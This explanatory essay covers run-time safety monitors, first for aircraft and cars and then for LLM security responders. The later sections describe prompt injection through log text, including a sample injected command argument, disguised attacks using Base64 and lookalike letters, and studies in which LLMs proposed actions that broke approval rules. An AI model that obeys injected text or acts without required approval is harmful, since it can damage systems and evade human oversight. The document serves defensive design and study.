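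The usual protection at the time was to run the same program on several computers and use the majority's output. This guards against a broken computer, but it makes upgrades harder. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it, however good the upgrade is. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the third.

Simplex instead keeps a trusted controller ready beside the new one. The two controllers can give different outputs as long as both meet the same safety requirements, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep airline passengers alive. Sha and colleagues demonstrated Simplex with a computer balancing an upright pendulum. They invited audience members to insert bugs into the control program while it ran, and report that the changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

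Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting problem. Suppose a team has a slow sorting program that it has proved correct and a fast one that it cannot verify. The system runs the fast program first but lets it only rearrange the items, not add, delete or alter them. It then checks the order in one pass through the list. If the items are out of order, or a timer runs out first, the slow program sorts them. The final result is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that even a person could take the fast program's place.

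Flying is harder to check than sorting, because often no one can tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha proposes checking only whether the command would leave the aircraft in a condition that the simple controller can handle. If it would, the command goes through, even if it is wrong. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal controller is complex and was new with the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 with more than 25 years of service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary one is stable.

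This works only if faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component and the simple component always runs on time. One way to secure the timing is to give the trusted program higher processor priority, so that a runaway controller cannot use up the computing time the fallback needs.

### Desired input, actual input and the safe set

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) is a tutorial on the mathematics. The state x is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as an aircraft's position, speed and attitude. The primary controller produces a desired input. The run-time assurance system turns this into the actual input, which goes to the control surfaces or the engine. The actual input must keep the system safe and should match the desired input as far as safety permits.

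Engineers write each safety rule as an inequality. If two aircraft in formation must stay at least 30 metres apart, the rule is

separation − 30 ≥ 0

The constraint set, C, contains every state in which all such rules hold at this moment. A wingman 31 metres from the leader is in C even if the gap is closing too fast for any turn, climb or descent to prevent a collision.

The safe set, S, leaves such states out. It has to lie inside C, and it has to be forward invariant under some controller, which means that

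if x is in S now, x is in S at every later time

A system that starts in S and uses that controller therefore never breaks a rule. A safe set depends on the controller and the strength of the actuators, so better brakes give a car a larger one. The viability kernel is the largest safe set a machine can have. It contains every state from which some possible control would keep all the rules forever.

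A safe set can easily be too small to be useful. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of these methods, point out that a robot can avoid every collision by never moving. They also recall early self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

### A car, a wall and the switching rule

Take a car heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

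20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

When the car is 30 metres from the wall, it has not broken the rule "do not touch the wall", but even with full braking from that point it will hit the wall at 10 metres per second. The car is therefore in the constraint set but already outside the safe set. A monitor that intervened only when the rule was broken would be too late to prevent the crash.

Brakes also take time to act. If half a second passes between the decision and the first slowing, and the car holds its speed meanwhile, it covers another 10 metres and needs 50 in all. For distance d, speed v, delay τ and braking b, the spare distance is

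h = d − vτ − v²/2b

and the car is safe as long as h is not negative.

The monitor predicts where the car will be one control cycle after carrying out the desired input and checks h there, because once h is negative at the car's present position, it is too late to act. If the predicted h is zero or more, the input goes through. Otherwise the fallback brakes immediately.

Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and the primary controller keeps demanding 20 metres per second. At 53 metres from the wall, the next command would take the car to 51, which leaves a metre to spare, so the monitor lets it through. At 51 metres, the next command would take the car to 49, so the monitor applies the brakes. The car rolls 10 metres before they bite, takes 40 to stop and ends up a metre from the wall. (A tenth of a second after the brake command, the car is 49 metres away, but only 0.4 seconds of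 the delay remain. The monitor has to count the delay down, or it will wrongly conclude that the car is lost.)

The 10-metre allowance is based on constant speed during the delay. If the primary controller accelerates the car at 2 metres per second squared until the brakes engage, the car covers 10.25 metres, reaches 21 metres per second and then needs 44.1 metres to stop, for a total of over 54 metres. A designer therefore has to allow for the worst thing the primary controller can do before the fallback takes over.

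The proof that the car never hits the wall is a short induction. The car starts in the safe set. Any command that passes the check keeps it there, and any command that fails triggers the fallback, which by definition also keeps it there. Hsu and colleagues prove a general version that holds for any primary controller. The fallback must always be available, even if it never has to run.

Run-time assurance is attractive for software that learns because the safety proof doesn't depend on how the primary controller chooses its commands. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace that controller without repeating the safety verification. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller, and they advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller would do the job or ordinary testing is sufficient. The extra components cost money, can themselves fail and give an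 attacker more targets.

The designer also has to decide when the primary controller gets control back. If the switch happens as soon as the danger has passed, the car may brake for a tenth of a second, speed up for the next tenth and brake again. Engineers call this chattering, and it wears out actuators and shakes passengers. A latched system avoids it by keeping the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as the car stopping or a person checking it.

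### Replacing the command or adjusting it

Switching replaces the whole command. The alternative is to change it as little as possible. On every cycle, the computer looks for the input closest to the desired one that also satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the spare distance is changing and α is a number the designer chooses. A function h that can always satisfy this condition is a control barrier function. With α at 0.5 per second, a car with 20 metres to spare may use them up at no more than 10 metres per second. As h approaches zero, so does the permitted rate, and the car never crosses the boundary.

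For the car, leaving out the delay, h is d − v²/2b. If u is the acceleration, the condition works out as

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

At 20 metres per second, with the same brakes and α at 0.5, the two methods compare as follows.

| Distance to wall | Spare distance h | Switching | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | No change | Accelerate at no more than 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | No change | Do not accelerate |
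| 60 m | 20 m | No change | Brake at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | 0 m | Brake at 5 m/s² | Brake at 5 m/s² |

The barrier method makes smaller changes but starts much earlier. Raising α to 1 makes the intervention later and more abrupt, and the car may then hold its speed at 60 metres.

The condition can limit the car's acceleration only if the acceleration affects h's rate of change. Distance to the wall would not work as h, because its rate of change at any instant depends only on the car's speed, which the pedals cannot change instantly. There must also always be a possible command that satisfies the condition. For the car, full braking does, because it keeps the spare distance constant. Hsu and colleagues describe finding a valid function for complicated machines as an open research problem.

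Researchers disagree about whether the barrier method causes chattering in practice. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its gradual corrections eliminate chattering. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering among the method's faults, along with the computing time needed to solve an optimisation problem on every cycle. It recommends Simplex where computing power and time are short. They may disagree because the theory assumes continuous correction, while a real computer corrects in steps.

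### A formula in advance or a simulation in flight

The car has an explicit safe set, which is one given by a formula, so the monitor only has to put in the distance and the speed. Most machines are too complicated for an exact explicit safe set. Hsu and colleagues say that the standard numerical method for finding the largest safe set can handle only about six continuous variables, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. A rigid aircraft has twelve, three each for position, velocity, attitude and rotation.

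The monitor can instead simulate the fallback, starting from the state the desired input would lead to. Let φ(t) be the predicted state after the fallback has been running for t seconds. The starting state is safe if

φ(t) is in C for every t from 0 to T, and φ(T) is in B

where B is a small set that engineers already know to be safe. For the car, B is every position in which it stands still short of the wall. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, but it can circle over clear ground, and a spacecraft can coast in an orbit that keeps its distance. The safe set is then implicit, since nobody ever writes down its boundary.

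This approach works well when conditions change. If a new obstacle appears, the next simulation can include it, so the engineers don't have to compute a new safe set. But the simulation has to run on every cycle, and its errors tend to grow the further ahead it predicts. It also checks only separate moments, so it could miss a brief violation between two of them unless the designers add a margin.

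Simulation can make it unnecessary to verify the fallback in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) treats both controllers as black boxes. The fallback produces a recovery plan, and a trusted checker simulates it. If the plan fails the check, the system can follow the last plan that passed. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. The proof still depends on the checker and its model of the aircraft.

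Combining the two kinds of intervention with the two kinds of safe set gives four designs. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) tried all four in simulation in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*. A 12-kilogram spacecraft started almost 10 kilometres from another and flew towards it under an aggressive controller that ignored the speed limits. One limit tightened as the craft approached, from about 4.3 metres per second at one kilometre away to 0.2 at contact. Another capped the speed along each axis at 10 metres per second.

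All four designs kept the spacecraft within the limits. Their average computing times over 100 simulations, as multiples of the shortest, were:

| Design | Computing time |
|---|---|
| Explicit set, switching | 1.00 |
| Explicit set, barrier function | 3.25 |
| Implicit set, switching | 11.31 |
| Implicit set, barrier function | 13.33 |

Simulating the fallback took far more computation than optimising the command, even though the simulations covered only five seconds. The implicit switching design also chattered. Dunlap and colleagues recommend an explicit set wherever engineers can define one. They recommend switching for computers with little processing power, and barrier functions for real operations if the computer can run them fast enough.

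The docking problem suits explicit sets better than most problems would. Dunlap and colleagues argue that the thrusters were strong enough to keep the craft within the speed limits from any state that already met them. The constraint set was therefore also the safe set, and no separate formula had to be derived. For the car and the wall the two sets differ, so engineers have to derive the safe set's boundary first. The computing times do not include that work.

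### Auto GCAS

The most persuasive evidence for run-time assurance comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which overrides the pilot of a fighter that is about to fly into the ground. Pilots can black out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up or focus on a target for too long. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to crashes in which a controllable aircraft hit the ground.

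Auto GCAS uses switching and an implicit safe set. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began, and compares this path, plus a safety buffer, with a digital map of the terrain. When the buffered path meets the terrain, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft will clear the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

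The F-16 version has only this one recovery, although a tailored manoeuvre might sometimes lose less height. Engineers could verify a single manoeuvre beforehand, and it takes little computing to predict. Hobbs and colleagues say pilots also trusted the system more because they recognised the manoeuvre from their training. A related system for preventing mid-air collisions chooses among nine manoeuvres.

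In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness over the Arizona desert during a turn of almost 9 g at more than 400 knots. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, called "two recover" as the student passed 12,500 feet, again at 11,000, and a third time, terrified, at 9,000. Around the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

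*Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) cites an *Aviation Week* article and describes this as the fourth confirmed save. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) reports that the test team at Edwards Air Force Base later met a trainee from an allied country with the call sign Ocho, who was probably the same pilot.

The designers listed preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. To avoid doing harm, the system must let the pilot interrupt a recovery, and it must not start one during aerial refuelling, at too low a speed or after a failure in equipment it relies on. To avoid interfering, it must stay inactive during landings and let the pilot switch it off.

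Hobbs and colleagues call this order critical to pilots' acceptance, though it looks odd for a collision avoidance system. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off, and then it could not prevent any collisions. Air Combat Command reflects the same concern when it writes that the system should activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision.

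Engineers quantified "too early" by measuring the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If Auto GCAS acts with less time than that left, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the activation does not count as a nuisance.

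The window for an automatic pull-up is narrow, because pulling up too early annoys pilots who know what they are doing and pulling up too late lets the aircraft hit the ground. The student's F-16 was losing more than 900 feet a second on average, so it would lose at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. Pilots flying low on purpose can select a mode with smaller buffers, which causes fewer nuisance activations but gives less protection.

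The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two pilots died in ground collisions in the last two months of that year, and that the new system saved two within its first four months. Lockheed Martin's undated page *Auto GCAS* gives the highest published count, 12 saves and 13 pilots, while the Air Force Research Laboratory gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The F-35 received the system in 2019. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician working on F-16 components that March.

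These rescues are real, and the video of the 2016 dive is strong evidence. But a count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent and any times it pulled up unnecessarily. The research laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes is a different kind of estimate, since nobody could calculate that figure from a dozen rescues.

### A neural network that steers on the runway

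Collins Aerospace applied the idea behind Auto GCAS, which supervises a human pilot, to a neural network in a research programme for the US defence agency DARPA. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the problem Boeing set, in which an aircraft taxis by itself using a network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline based on camera images. The assurance system has to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway without stopping it unnecessarily.

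Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional means. One uses satellite navigation (GPS) and is normally preferred. Another finds the centreline with ordinary image processing and takes over if GPS is missing or less accurate. When neither is available, the third starts from the last good position and adds up accelerations from the inertial sensors. A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence.

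The system then commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT, depending on where the aircraft is and where it would end up if it braked. Slowing down reduces the room the aircraft needs to stop. It also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' uncertainty to fall, so the aircraft may not have to halt. Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, which helps determine when the aircraft can resume after an intervention.

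To provoke errors, the team trained the network badly. One version learned only from morning images and then had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another learned only from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, but gives no figures for how often they succeeded or how often they stopped the aircraft unnecessarily. The demonstration shows that the parts can work together, but not how well.

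Collins also generated the software that selects the monitor and issues the commands from a formal specification, with a proof that it was correct. The proof covers the decision logic, but the distance estimates still come from sensors and image processing that could be wrong. Cofer asks, more generally, whether engineers can always build a monitor and a fallback that are simpler to verify than the network. They can on a runway, because GPS measures almost exactly the quantity in the safety rule. That also makes the runway an easy case, since an aircraft with good GPS has less need for the network.

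### What the guarantee assumes

All these systems depend on an adequate model. Suppose the road is wet and the car's brakes slow it by only 2.5 metres per second every second. It now needs 80 metres to stop, plus 10 for the delay. A monitor designed for a dry road will start braking about 50 metres from the wall, and the car will hit it at roughly 14 metres per second. The proof is still valid, but it assumes stronger braking than the car has on a wet road.

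The standard remedy is to assume the worst braking the road could give and intervene at 90 metres, which is 40 metres earlier than necessary on a dry road. A designer who allows for more uncertainty has to accept more nuisance activations, which can have the effects seen with the Auto GCAS pilots.

The monitor also needs trustworthy measurements of the state. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the theory assumes perfect measurements. Engineers can manage small errors if they know how large the errors can be. If the car's speed reading may be 1 metre per second too low and its distance reading 3 metres too high, the monitor can assume a speed of 21 metres per second and a wall 3 metres closer than measured. It then needs about 58 metres, instead of the 50 it would need with perfect readings.

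Larger faults require independent checks. A failed navigation unit could indicate that an upright aircraft is upside down, and Auto GCAS would then roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers added hardware and software tests to detect such failures, and the system does not activate when a test finds one. They designed the tests for equipment faults, not deliberately falsified data.

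Sha and colleagues stated another assumption in 1995, that the machine's states are observable. A monitor can use a rule only if it can check whether the rule holds. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex for machines controlled by foundation models, the broad class of AI models that includes LLMs. They warn that a monitor cannot check some properties during operation, because those properties depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour, or take too long to compute.

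Sometimes engineers can replace a rule that a monitor cannot check with a stricter one that it can. A robot in an unmapped building cannot sense what is behind the next corner, so its monitor cannot check the rule "do not hit anything" there. Hsu and colleagues show that the robot is still safe if it moves only where it could stop within space it has already detected as empty. The proof assumes that nothing else in the building moves, and the robot has to slow down at every corner.

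There must also be enough warning time, because the vehicle keeps moving during measurement, computation, switching and braking. At 20 metres per second, it travels 20 metres while a monitor takes a full second to reach a decision, before the brakes receive the command. In the version of Simplex that runs on three computers, Sha and colleagues proved that the other computers replace a misbehaving leader within twice the longest sampling period after its error becomes detectable. At that speed, with samples every tenth of a second, the vehicle would travel up to 4 metres before the replacement.

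Finally, the fallback has to work from every point where the monitor might switch to it. Auto GCAS cannot rely on a pull-up when the aircraft is flying too slowly or its nose is too high relative to the airflow. The designers therefore blocked the recovery in those conditions and required a warning to the pilot when the speed is too low. Blocking the recovery prevents a harmful manoeuvre but leaves the aircraft without Auto GCAS protection in those conditions.

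This can be much harder when the system must enforce several safety rules. An aircraft may be about to hit the ground and enter a forbidden zone at the same time, and the pull-up that avoids the ground may take it into the zone. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular system that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, even if this means entering the zone. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both rules, but it takes much more time and money to develop.

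The car has the same difficulty if a lorry is following it closely. Braking at 50 metres still keeps the car from hitting the wall, but the lorry may run into it from behind. The car's safe set then has to account for the lorry's position and brakes, and the monitor must act while there is still room to slow down gently.

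## Checking an LLM responder's actions before they run

An aircraft's monitor predicts where the next command will lead and checks that the aircraft would still be in the safe set. Nobody can predict a company network's next state that well, so developers of LLM responders usually check the action itself. The LLM must output its decision as a structured action, such as "isolate host: FIN-22", and ordinary code checks whether it may run. The action must be on a list of permitted actions and have valid arguments. The code can also check that any earlier steps the rules require have happened and that a named person has given any required approval.

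### The list and the arguments

A closed action vocabulary is a fixed list of the only actions the software will execute for the LLM. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues built one into a system that collects security events from company machines and responds to them (*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, 2026). Their vocabulary has six actions, which they call intents: block an IP address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, and run a custom script from a template.

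The LLM chooses an intent and its argument, but a central manager writes the command. For example, if the LLM chooses "block IP address" with the argument 203.0.113.7, the manager inserts the address into the template for the target machine's operating system. The command runs only if the intent is on the list, the argument fits a strict pattern for its type, and the finished command uses an approved program and contains no characters with a special meaning on the command line.

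Suppose an intruder's text in a log leads the LLM to give the address as "203.0.113.7; rm -rf /". On an unprotected Linux machine, a command with that argument could block the address and then start deleting files. An IP address cannot contain a semicolon, so the manager rejects the argument and never builds the command.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) writes this kind of gate as a function:

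σ(action, parameters, context) → allow or deny

If σ contains no LLM, always gives the same output for the same inputs and checks every action, then nothing the LLM writes can cause an action that is not on the list or that σ denies. The paper calls this an authorisation guarantee, not a guarantee about how the LLM behaves. The LLM can still recommend a foolish action, which will run if σ allows it.

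Ensuring that every action passes through σ is hard. If the responder can also reach a server through a forgotten administrator account, the list doesn't limit what it does there. Safety also depends on what the list allows. A single valid "delete file" command can do a lot of damage, and an intent that ran any script the LLM wrote would let the responder do anything a script can do, so the manager supplies the script templates.

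*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) recommends the same general pattern for any AI agent that uses tools, with each call validated before it takes effect. Besides improving safety, this helps with debugging, because a rejected call helps engineers find out whether the fault lies in the plan, the interface or the surroundings.

### Three passes over one plan

Some rules apply to a sequence of actions. Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *SOCpilot*, check such rules on response plans that an LLM drafts for analysts in a security operations centre (SOC). The LLM doesn't execute anything. It chooses from five actions: collect forensics, isolate host, reset administrator credentials, block an outgoing address, and restore host. Four rules apply:

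- If the evidence shows a reverse shell, a connection that gives an intruder a command line on the machine, the plan must contain the intrusion by isolating the host.
- Forensic collection must come before restoration.
- Restoring a host needs approval.
- Isolating a host needs approval.

The last two are approval gates, which let an action run only after a named person has authorised it. A program called the verifier applies the rules in a fixed order and repairs the plan as it goes. Suppose the LLM proposes a single action, "restore host", which would return the machine to service but could destroy the evidence of how the intruder got in.

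1. The first pass inserts any mandatory action that is missing. There is no reverse shell here, so it changes nothing.
2. The second pass finds a restoration with no forensic collection before it, and inserts "collect forensics".
3. The third pass finds no record of approval for the restoration, and removes it.

The plan now contains only "collect forensics", and the verifier has recorded two violations. The verifier always repairs the same plan in the same way, and running it again on the repaired plan changes nothing. Barbieri and colleagues chose fixed rules over a second LLM as judge partly because fixed rules give repeatable results.

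The repaired plan follows the rules, but it no longer restores the machine. The verifier has another setting that keeps the restoration and marks it as waiting for approval, which seems more useful to an analyst who has to get the machine working again.

Fixed rules can also conflict. If a plan for a reverse shell left out isolation, the first pass would insert "isolate host" and the third would remove it unless the record contained an approval. This conflict never arose in the study because no incident matched the reverse-shell rule. A team that writes rules like these should test them in combination.

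### What SOCpilot found in 800 plans

Barbieri and colleagues took 200 closed incidents, mostly malware and suspicious activity, from one financial-sector SOC. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted two plans for each incident, one with the rules written into the prompt and one without. Both prompts marked which actions needed approval.

| Model | Rules in the prompt | Plans with a violation | Proposed actions that analysts also took | The same, after repair |
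|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | No | 36% | 83% | 95% |
| Claude | Yes | 87% | 67% | 93% |
| GPT | No | 54% | 81% | 98% |
| GPT | Yes | 47% | 81% | 97% |

Giving Claude the rules made it break them more than twice as often. GPT improved slightly, by an amount Barbieri and colleagues call borderline-detectable. Three reruns produced nearly the same overall rates. The study measured what the models proposed and did not look for the cause. A prompt with several rules about restoring hosts may make a model more likely to propose restoring one, but this is untested. A team cannot assume that an LLM will follow a policy just because it is in the prompt.

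The verifier removed 466 actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations) and changed 56 per cent of the plans. Violations fell almost to zero, but this result is much weaker than it sounds because the verifier deletes exactly the actions that the study counts as violations.

Barbieri and colleagues also stress that the repairs never removed a step the analysts had taken. But no analyst's record in these incidents contained "restore host", so deleting the 431 restorations could not have removed such a step and was bound to raise the share of remaining actions that matched the analysts'.

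A plan counted as a violation if it included a gated action with no approval on record, and 87 per cent of Claude's plans did. But these plans were drafts for an analyst to review, and a draft that recommends restoring a server will often reach the analyst before anyone has approved the restoration. Some of the violations may have been sensible suggestions that an analyst would have approved.

The analysts' own plans had no violations, but the comparison favours them. Barbieri and colleagues reconstructed these plans by matching 1,147 tasks in the case records to the five actions, and matched about half of the tasks on a single keyword. They also inferred the analysts' approvals from this mapping, because they had no approval logs. The verifier removed 35 isolations, the same number that the models proposed and the analysts had not carried out. This suggests that an isolation counted as approved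 whenever the analyst had also carried it out.

Only the two approval rules ever fired. In a separate check with 14 actions and 18 candidate rules, 17 of the rules fired, which shows that the code for inserting and ordering actions works, but not how often LLMs break such rules. The study also gives little evidence about other SOCs, because it covered only one institution and five actions.

The models' most worrying disagreement with the analysts was over the action "reset administrator credentials". Across the 800 plans, the models left it out 515 times when the analyst had done it. No rule required a reset, so the verifier did not add one. If an intruder has stolen an administrator's password, a plan without a reset may let them back in.

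### Forty-one proposals, and four that missed the point

Koutidis and colleagues tested their six intents on a live system with 54 simulated alerts. The LLM proposed 41 actions:

| Simulated attack | Alerts | Proposed actions | Did they fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 26 | 36 address blocks | Yes |
| Reverse shell | 14 | 1 process kill | Right action, wrong target |
| Misuse of a valid account | 14 | 4 address blocks | No; the expected action was to disable the user |

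The system was in manual mode, so it held all 41 proposals for approval and ran none of them. Each proposal came 19 to 58 seconds after the alert.

In the third attack, the intruder logs in with a real user's account. Disabling the account would shut the intruder out of it. The LLM instead blocked the address that stood out in the log, so the intruder could log in again with the same password from another address. If the blocked address belonged to a gateway shared by remote staff, the block would also cut them off.

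Yet "block IP address" is on the list, and the address was valid. Koutidis and colleagues count this as a success for containment because the LLM's mistake stayed within a permitted set of actions. Restricting the LLM to that set is better than letting it run anything, but the set is "safe" only in the sense that someone approved its actions in advance. An approved action can still be useless or harmful in a particular incident.

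Argument checks can catch some errors like the mistaken process kill, but not all of them. The LLM took its target from the wrong field of the alert, and Koutidis and colleagues say the manager would have rejected that target because its format was wrong. If the LLM had copied the number of another running process, the format would have been correct, and the command could have stopped the wrong program.

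Missing actions are harder to catch because a gate that checks proposed actions can't flag one the LLM never proposed. Fourteen reverse-shell alerts led to one proposal. SOCpilot's mandatory rules can fill such gaps, but only if someone has written a rule for that kind of incident.

### Screening what the LLM reads

Koutidis and colleagues also tried to stop bad proposals earlier, by screening the text the LLM reads. The main danger is prompt injection, in which someone plants text written so that the model treats it as instructions. They used the NeMo Guardrails toolkit to build a proxy in front of the LLM. The proxy uses one extra LLM call to check the input for injections and another to check the reply for sensitive data.

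The LLM alone recognised 50 of 200 test attacks, a recall of 25.0 per cent. Adding the proxy raised recall to 94.5 per cent (189 attacks), and the proxy wrongly blocked only one of 1,000 harmless log lines. The median delay rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds because a message that passes needs three LLM calls in a row, so one machine handling requests in turn would get through about 6,100 a day. The delay is acceptable if a person has to approve the action anyway, but much too long for deciding whether to let someone log in.

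A smaller model that decided which messages needed the full screening cut the median delay to 0.18 seconds, but recall fell to 58.0 per cent. A simple filter for disguised text worked better. It needed no LLM and raised the proxy's recall slightly, to 95.0 per cent, but hardly changed the delay.

The 94.5 per cent comes from a fairly unrepresentative set of attacks. Koutidis and colleagues took 150 prompts from three public collections, which researchers use to test whether chatbots refuse harmful requests, and placed them in log formats. They made the other 50 by disguising some of these prompts, for example with lookalike letters or Base64 encoding. An obviously harmful request is conspicuous in a server log. An intruder trying to avoid detection would more likely write "planned maintenance on FIN-22, expect alerts until 06:00", and the test gives little evidence of whether the proxy would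 catch that.

### AgentSpec: rules between an agent and its tools

SOCpilot checks a whole plan before an analyst sees it. An agent that acts directly decides one step at a time, so the checks have to sit between the LLM and its tools. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small language for writing them. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. A security team could write:

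```
rule @inspect_server_isolation
trigger
    isolate_host
check
    is_server
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Before the agent isolates a machine, the software runs `is_server`, an ordinary function that could look the machine up in the company's inventory. If the machine is a server, the agent has to wait for a person. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action or make the LLM reconsider. Evaluating a rule's conditions took about 3 milliseconds for a coding agent whose average run lasted 25 seconds.

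Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe code runs. Its rules fired on 333 of the agent's 422 attempts to run code, or 333 of 364 (91 per cent) after excluding two of the 25 test categories, where the agent's code turned out not to contain the requested flaw. The researchers then acted as the user, inspected the flagged code and allowed 58 of the 333 attempts as harmless. A tired analyst on a night shift might inspect the code less carefully.

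They had also written the rules from descriptions of the same risks that the test covered. Rules do much worse outside the setting they were written for. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) took AgentSpec rules written for one set of tools and applied them to another set, where the rules caught almost nothing. A rule about Slack's messaging tool, for example, doesn't match an email tool with a different name. A security team that changes its firewall supplier may therefore have to rewrite its rules.

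Rules also tend to describe visible operations. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) tested AgentSpec with a small set of rules covering file deletion, sending data out and access to system files. The study aimed to detect other kinds of failure, such as an agent gradually replacing its goal.

LLMs can help write the rules, with mixed results. OpenAI's o1 wrote rules that caught 87 per cent of risky code, but some covered only the sensitive files named in the examples. For a household robot, it turned a warning about dangerous spills into a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. A similar mistake in security response would be a rule that forbids isolating any server.

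### Progent: blocking whatever no rule allows

AgentSpec lets an action through unless a rule catches it, while *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks every tool call by default unless a rule allows it. A rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. Because each task needs different permissions, an LLM writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gets more information.

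That would be dangerous if an attacker's text could persuade the rule-writing LLM to add permissions. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one, using a solver that can settle logical questions exactly. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

so that it allows nothing new. Any widening needs approval. Suppose a responder may isolate any laptop in the Leeds office. A change that limits it to one laptop takes effect at once, but a change that adds a server has to wait.

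Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that injects instructions into the data agents read, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB, another benchmark. These runs approved every policy widening automatically, to imitate a careless user. With careful human review, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6 per cent of policy changes were widenings, so the reviewer would have had little to do.

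An outside test was less favourable. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller open model. The attack success rate fell from 46.5 to 5.6 per cent, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack also fell, from 79.2 to 62.5 per cent. The exact figures deserve some caution because there were only 16 tasks and Yu, Kim and Choi have a rival system.

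Their explanation of the failures is more useful than the scores. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks came from requests to pay a bill that didn't name the account. A policy based on the request could not restrict the payment to the right account, so it allowed payment to the attacker's account. Incident response has this problem nearly all the time. A request such as "Contain this incident" doesn't name a host or an address, so the responder has to find the target in alerts and logs, some of which the intruder may have written.

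Yu, Kim and Choi's own system, NOMOS, takes its rules from a written company policy. For banking, the agent may pay only accounts that the user has named or that appear in the payment history. No payment reached the attacker's account in 288 tests, but in eight the agent sent the injected payment to a payee already in the history, which the policy permits. Blocking an address when the account needed disabling is the same kind of mistake.

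Translating a policy into rules can also introduce errors. For an airline's policy, the LLM produced 79 candidate rules, and only 10 remained after NOMOS's automatic checks and repairs. One policy required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The LLM's rule also blocked the tools for looking up the user, which made authentication impossible. Security teams could easily write a similar rule, such as one that requires forensic evidence before any contact with the host that holds that evidence.

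Stricter lists can also block legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) limited a banking agent to known payees, and task success without attacks fell from 100 to 80 per cent because the list blocked a genuine first payment. The two recent models in that test had resisted the standard attack without added defences, so on this benchmark the list reduced task success and brought little benefit. A list of known targets is even less suitable for incident response, because the address to block is often new. A list of machines that the responder must not touch without approval is more practical.

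### Rules about sequences

A series of permitted actions can still break a rule. SOCpilot requires forensic collection before restoration, but its rules don't distinguish between machines. A plan that collects evidence from a laptop and then restores a server has the two actions in the right order, but the server's evidence may still be lost.

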